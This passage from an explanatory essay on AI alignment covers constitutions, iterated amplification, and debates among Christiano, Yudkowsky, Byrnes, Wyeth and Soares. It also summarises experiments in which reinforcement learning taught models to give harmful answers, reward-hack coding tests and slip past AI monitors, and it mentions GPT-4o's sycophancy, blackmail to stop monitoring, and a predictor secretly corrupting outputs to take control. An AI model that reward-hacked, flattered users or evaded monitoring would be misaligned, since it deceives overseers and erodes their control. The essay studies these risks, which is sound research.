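The best reason to use a written ideal is that it can be better than any available person. The manager's page rules out the excuses she sometimes invents, and a constitution can specify traits that are rare in the training text. A description can also include reasons, and including them affected how models generalised in the experiments on midtraining with a model spec. Once a model can play the character described, training it also takes few or no human demonstrations.

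People outside the company can also read a published spec. Lambert points out that this lets users tell whether behaviour they dislike is deliberate or a fault in training, and gives regulators a document to work from. No one can similarly inspect the values of the millions of anonymous people who wrote a base model's training text.

However, publishing a description of the ideal doesn't ensure that a model will match it. OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. In April 2025, an update tuned on users' approval made GPT-4o flatter people absurdly, and OpenAI's tests missed the problem before release. Lambert warns that one company may put great effort into a mediocre spec while another barely follows an excellent one, and outsiders can't tell which is happening.

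A deeper objection is that the document leaves so much to its interpreters. In most of these experiments, a model wrote the examples, and a model judged the results or wrote the test questions. If those models misinterpret the document in the same way, the trained system can score well and still not be the character its developers had in mind. Human raters would help with ordinary cases but may disagree about unusual ones, such as the junior colleague and the birthday.

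That makes the description more useful for criticising an assistant than for certifying that it is a faithful copy. If the manager's software invents a dentist's appointment, anyone can see it has broken the rule on her page. If it gives the colleague the hour, the manager may have to decide whether that was a mistake, then write the answer down for next time.

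## Going beyond the original

An exact copy of the manager would handle her calendar about as well as she does. It might work faster, but it would get stuck on the same problems, and developers usually want a system that can solve them. Her records can't show what she would do with greater abilities. If developers use RL to make the copy more capable, they reward results she never produced, and this training may also change the system's goals.

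Some researchers hope to make systems more capable without giving up imitation, by changing whom or what the systems imitate. Others accept RL and test whether the good character a model learned earlier survives it.

### Imitating a person who has help

After rejecting the copycat, Christiano developed a scheme called iterated amplification, in which the exemplar is a person assisted by earlier versions of the system. With the manager, it might go like this:

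1. Train a system, $A_0$, to imitate what she can do with a question in one hour.
2. Give her ten copies of $A_0$ and a larger question. She divides it among them and combines their answers.
3. Train a new system, $A_1$, to imitate the answers that she and the ten copies produce together.
4. Give her ten copies of $A_1$ and repeat.

Suppose that in the first round she wants to know which of her 200 regular meetings to drop next year. She can review about 20 in an hour, so she writes instructions and gives 20 meetings to each of ten copies of $A_0$. The copies send back recommendations with reasons. Two of them recommend dropping different meetings with the same client, so she keeps one of those meetings. The question and her final list become one demonstration. $A_1$ trains on many such demonstrations until it can produce a good list without the ten copies.

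The list took eleven hours of work, and she did only one of them. If $W_n$ is the number of hours of work behind an answer from $A_n$, then

$$W_0 = 1, \qquad W_{n+1} = 1 + 10\,W_n,$$

so the next three systems give answers worth 11, 111 and 1,111 hours. She never spends more than an hour on a demonstration. These figures assume that every question divides cleanly and that each system learns everything the assisted manager can do.

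Yudkowsky doubts that the scheme would work, but he thinks its great attraction is that nothing in it rewards a result. Suppose developers use RL to get a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can check that it solves the cube, but they can't easily rule out that it also does something else, such as sending radio signals by manipulating the computer's memory. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer would write only the kind of program she would write.

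Christiano compares the scheme to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo's network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from them to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search would choose. The next search starts from the improved network. Yudkowsky answers that the rules of Go determine who won, which keeps the training from going wrong, whereas an assisted person has only her own judgment. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he believes people would eventually reach good enough answers.

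Yudkowsky also doubts that a system made of good parts will itself be good. He imagines workers who each live for one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. A long chain of them might carry out the steps of an advanced engineering design that none of them understands. Their good intentions can't affect the design, because nobody in the chain can tell what it is for. Christiano replies that bad aims come from particular pressures in a system, so he hopes to combine the workers in ways that avoid those pressures. He thinks they mainly disagree about how far thinking can be divided into parts, and he wants to settle this by experiment.

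### How much infidelity can the scheme tolerate?

$A_1$ is an imperfect copy of a manager who relied on imperfect copies of herself, and each round adds another layer of imperfect copying. Yudkowsky asks how quickly the original guarantee weakens as these imperfections accumulate. If each hour of work has a 0.1% chance of containing a slip, and the slips are independent, an answer from $A_3$, which takes 1,111 hours of work, has about a 67% chance of containing at least one ($1 - 0.999^{1111} \approx 0.67$).

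Yudkowsky thinks the danger depends on how the imitation falls short of the original. If it were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, Yudkowsky would trust it almost as much as he trusts Christiano. If human judges merely couldn't tell it from a person, he would not trust it at all, since it might do any harm they can't detect.

He adds that imitating an original exactly is harder than outperforming it. It is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A system that could imitate people closely enough for the scheme would therefore already be very capable, and developers would have to trust it before the scheme began.

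In the version of the scheme that Yudkowsky had heard, developers would train a million different predictors and compare them with real people wherever the predictors disagreed. He estimated how many comparisons this might take. Suppose the imitated workers exchange a quadrillion messages, and a treacherous predictor needs to corrupt only a billion of them, or one in a million. It has to move about a millionth of its probability away from what the real person would write, so each comparison multiplies the odds on that predictor by about 0.999999. After a million comparisons the odds are still 37% of their starting value, and reducing them a thousandfold takes about seven million. Each comparison requires a person to think for a day. Christiano expected a cleverer method to need only a few comparisons per bad predictor, though he was by then pessimistic about using large groups of predictors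 at all.

His main reply is that he doesn't need perfect imitation, which he also considers implausible. The copies can make many mistakes as long as they keep a few properties. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* identifies corrigibility as the most important of these, which roughly means being helpful to the user and keeping her in control. If the only mistake that matters is an attempt to take control from the manager, and this happens once in a billion hours of work, then about one in 900,000 answers from $A_3$ contains such an attempt.

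This makes the scheme far more tolerant of slips, but someone still has to show that the rate is that low. The slips are also unlikely to be independent, because the manager's ten assistants are all copies of one system and share its faults. Christiano accepts that the scheme needs more than imitation. A more capable overseer would have to inspect the system's reasoning during training, and developers would need ways to find the situations in which it would fail badly. He said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would largely give up hope for his approach.

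### Wyeth and Byrnes on copying a learner

In the version that Yudkowsky criticised, the imitated people work for only a day, because developers couldn't collect enough demonstrations that each took a month. But many of the most valuable things people do depend on learning over months or years. A long exchange about whether an imitator can copy this kind of learning began in 2025.

Cole Wyeth proposed starting with a faithful imitation of a person and then safely increasing its ability in stages. The plan relied on the claim, which Cohen and Hutter defend, that pure imitation is probably not an existential danger. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that the imitation would lose too much ability at the first stage. He sees general intelligence as less about knowing how to do many things than about being able to figure out new ones. Imitation might copy a person as she is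 at one moment but not the process by which she comes to understand a new subject. He pointed to base models, which are strong in areas that people already understand but whose weights don't change when they work something out.

Wyeth answered that humans learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a human should learn too. He agreed that current imitators aren't faithful enough in unfamiliar situations. But he thought AI systems would be much less dangerous if they never learned to handle such situations, and if they did learn, he saw no reason for imitators to lag far behind.

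Byrnes thought systems trained by imitation might lag behind permanently while other systems moved ahead. If nobody had ever played Go, an imitator would have nothing to copy, but a program could still master the game by playing against itself. Similarly, our ancestors invented language without anyone to imitate.

His main example was AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learns in exactly this way. Before each move, it searches ahead and consults a network of about 30 million parameters thousands of times. After the game, it updates the network using the result, and it repeats the whole process about fifty million times. Byrnes agreed that another network could easily learn to play like a finished AlphaZero. He doubted that it could learn to improve like AlphaZero, and he proposed a test:

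1. Train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches a rating of 2,500, about the level of a grandmaster.
2. Train an ordinary network on records of how AlphaZero played at every stage from beginner to 2,500.
3. Without changing the network's weights again, have it continue the improvement to 3,500.

A player rated 3,500 would score about 99.7% against one rated 2,500, so step 3 requires much new knowledge about chess. Byrnes was sure the network would fail, and Wyeth agreed. Byrnes then asked why copying a person's learning should be any different. When Wyeth realised the question was about future imitators as well as present ones, he said imitators could pass such a test if they could play about as many games as AlphaZero does, even without using its method of search and training.

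Gwern Branwen argued that a language model could do the searching in writing. A Go position with an estimated value for each move takes up a few hundred tokens, so a model could write out about 200 positions, look ahead, correct its estimates and train on the corrected versions. Byrnes didn't dispute this. He said he cared only that something has to change the weights as the system learns. In Branwen's version, further training on the model's own results does this.

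Byrnes therefore objects that if developers add a learning process to an imitator, it eventually stops being a pure imitator, so an argument that pure imitation is safe doesn't cover it. Suppose a program learns to play Pac-Man from people who are always nice to the ghosts. If developers then let it improve by RL on the game's score, he expects it to stop being nice very quickly.

Wyeth replied that he wanted a system that trains only by imitation but stays faithful for much longer, and therefore learns as the human would. He admitted that somebody might invent a method for AI systems to keep learning, but one that didn't carry over to imitation, or that AI systems might begin rapidly improving themselves before faithful imitation was possible.

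Byrnes (2026) set out his side of the exchange at more length in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He accepted that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could imitate a learner, but argued that on a real computer the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run them. In the discussion below the post, he added that if a language model did keep learning in this way, the learning would come from the program that trains it and not from imitation. Wyeth answered that a system could learn by imitation to run such a program.

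Byrnes then suggested a description that Wyeth accepted. Developers write down a whole family of learning methods, and imitation finds the member of the family that best matches the person. A small example shows how this could work. The manager expects meetings with a new client to last 30 minutes. The first one lasts 50, and she now expects 34. Suppose developers know that she revises her estimate $m$ after a meeting of length $x$ by the rule

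$$m \leftarrow m + k\,(x - m),$$

but they don't know $k$. Her records give $4 = 20k$, so $k$ is 0.2. If the next five meetings also last 50 minutes, both she and the copy will expect about 45. A copy of her latest answers alone would still say 34.

Imitation can therefore copy learning when the program already contains the right kind of rule. In this example one number was missing, and a single record supplied it. Nobody knows how to write down a family of rules that includes the way a person learns a science. Records would also be scarce, since ten years of one person's study is only one demonstration. So Byrnes's objection to current methods seems right. Wyeth's claim about a good enough imitation may be true, but it gives little help in building one.

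Byrnes also asked why Wyeth would need further stages if such a copy existed, since developers could run a million copies at 100 times human speed and put them to work on AI safety. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, and that there may be no right answer, since nobody has lived that long. He also wanted a way to exceed human ability in quality as well as speed.

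Even a copy that learns the way the manager does might end up with different aims, as she might after years of study. In the example, a copy with a slightly wrong $k$ does little harm because further meetings correct its estimate, but nothing similar corrects a copy that revises its aims in a slightly wrong way.

### Soares on imitating a researcher

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, bases an objection on a similar asymmetry. Karnofsky (2023), in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, describes the training plan that the two of them debated. Developers train a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, until it could in principle do the work of a leading alignment researcher. They then use about ten episodes of RL to teach it to act exactly as one particular researcher, Alice, would act. Both men agree that a fully faithful imitation of her should be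 safe. Soares thinks the plan would produce something else:

1. To be useful, the AI must keep acting like Alice on problems that nobody has faced before.
2. To predict her there, it needs habits such as reconsidering the goal, removing obstacles and keeping options open. These habits help with almost any goal, and human writing is full of them.
3. It also needs her restraint, meaning her refusal to do obviously dangerous things. Her records show this less often, and they fit other motives. An Alice who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips still wouldn't murder strangers for money, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips.
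4. The AI therefore picks up the useful habits well before it learns a restraint that holds in very strange situations.
5. On new problems, the AI notices when its habits aren't getting it anywhere and corrects them. It has no such reason to correct mistakes in its restraint.
6. The AI ends up dangerous or, if it never learns the habits, useless. After decoding every neuron in a network, for example, it might simply decode the first one again.

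Karnofsky thinks this could happen but is much less likely than Soares believes. He argues that avoiding obviously terrible acts may not take much training, and that an AI might do excellent research without reflecting on its own aims. Soares was about 85% confident, largely because he had imagined training runs in detail, but Karnofsky did not think this was a strong enough basis. A reader of the discussion replied that Karnofsky was partly relying on the copy being poor, which leaves developers to find a copy good enough to be useful but not good enough to be dangerous.

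The third step is the familiar problem that different goals can produce the same actions. The fourth is a claim about which of two things training teaches first, and neither Karnofsky nor Soares cites a measurement of this. Karnofsky suggested that Soares should become less confident if AI systems produce impressive alignment research while still being silly in other ways and showing no sign of dangerous aims.

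### Rewarding a good character for misbehaving

Byrnes uses a Pac-Man example to predict what happens when RL follows imitation. Khursheed and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained gpt-oss-20b on documents about its constitution, then on answers that followed the constitution, and finally with 60 steps of RL in which another model rewarded such answers. They then applied RL that rewarded breaking the rules.

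In the version with harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, the model was also penalized for answering the same requests in plain form. On new requests in mathematical form, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers 8% of the time before this training and 82% after 60 steps. The models with a trained character had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about level with the original. When the researchers kept rewarding adherence to the constitution on other requests, the rate after 120 steps was 65%. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm resisted about as well, so the delay didn't come from that rule.

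The character did affect how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. The models retained the rules but had learned to interpret them more narrowly.

In the other version, the models practised on coding tasks that they could pass by reward hacking. On one set of new tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models with a trained character also learned to cheat. On another set of coding tasks, AI monitors caught fewer of their hacks than of the original's. But on short writing tasks, which were unlike the training, the models with a trained character cheated about half as often as the original.

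The constitution had also taught a preference for American companies, which often faded even when the later RL didn't reward breaking any rule, but a preference for certain cheeses mostly survived. Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model and trained each character only once, and they describe the reward for harmful answers as very contrived. They also cite earlier work in which the effect of training against scheming weakened only slightly under later RL for ability. They suggest that a character may last better when later RL doesn't reward its opposite.

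### Documents that changed what a model said

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether documents could protect a model from later training. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this idea, defending it in debates and approving of its own hacks more than the original model did.

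They then used RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. They scored each finished model for misalignment by averaging ten measures, including whether it would frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. The five runs that learned to cheat without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the documents seem to have increased misalignment. Telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable kept its misalignment about as low as in models that never learned to cheat.

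Documents could still shape later learning when they didn't contradict what the model already associated with cheating. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on about 19,000 documents in which reward hackers judged acts by their consequences. After this copy learned to hack through RL, it made such judgments much more often, while the original model showed no such increase after the same RL. They conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. The documents didn't describe a good character, and the experiment used one model and one set of tasks, so it doesn't show that a constitution would fail in the same way.

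### Rewarding good traits

RL can also strengthen a character. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at OpenAI that mixed a small amount of data on good traits into ordinary RL. The data consisted of realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and the same amount of RL.

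The model with the extra data did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model also improved on tests unrelated to health. When they left out health and science, it still improved on health. Training on a narrow set of good examples can therefore have broad effects, as training on a narrow set of bad ones can.

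The good behaviour also persisted under pressure. Instructions to play a harmful character affected the model less than they affected the comparison model, while instructions to be more helpful worked equally well on both. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice. Its medical answers worsened somewhat less than those of a model without the good-trait training, and its behaviour on other subjects worsened much less. But the second model had not been through any RL, so ordinary RL might explain part of the difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not test whether the traits survive later RL that rewards something else.

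### What these results tell us about the dispute

Byrnes's claim about safety is that a learning process added after imitation can undo what imitation taught. Khursheed and colleagues' results support this where the reward conflicts with the character. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results show that the added process need not make a model worse, because developers can also reward the traits they want. Neither result restores the original argument for the copycat, because in both cases the finished model's behaviour depends on what the developers chose to reward, which imitation was supposed to avoid.

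These studies don't test Wyeth's proposal, because none of the models learned from a person how to keep learning. They also don't show whether imitation can capture the way a person masters a new subject, which is the dispute about ability. They provide no evidence about Soares's fourth step either, because none of the models was doing research beyond what people already know.

A more direct test of the dispute would be to train a model to imitate people who are both skilled and considerate, then use RL that rewards only skill, on tasks where being considerate doesn't affect the score. If the model stayed considerate as it became more skilled than the people it had imitated, Byrnes's worry would apply mainly to rewards that conflict with the character. If it became less considerate, just as the preference for American companies faded, developers would have to keep rewarding every trait they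 wanted to preserve, and could lose any they forgot to list.
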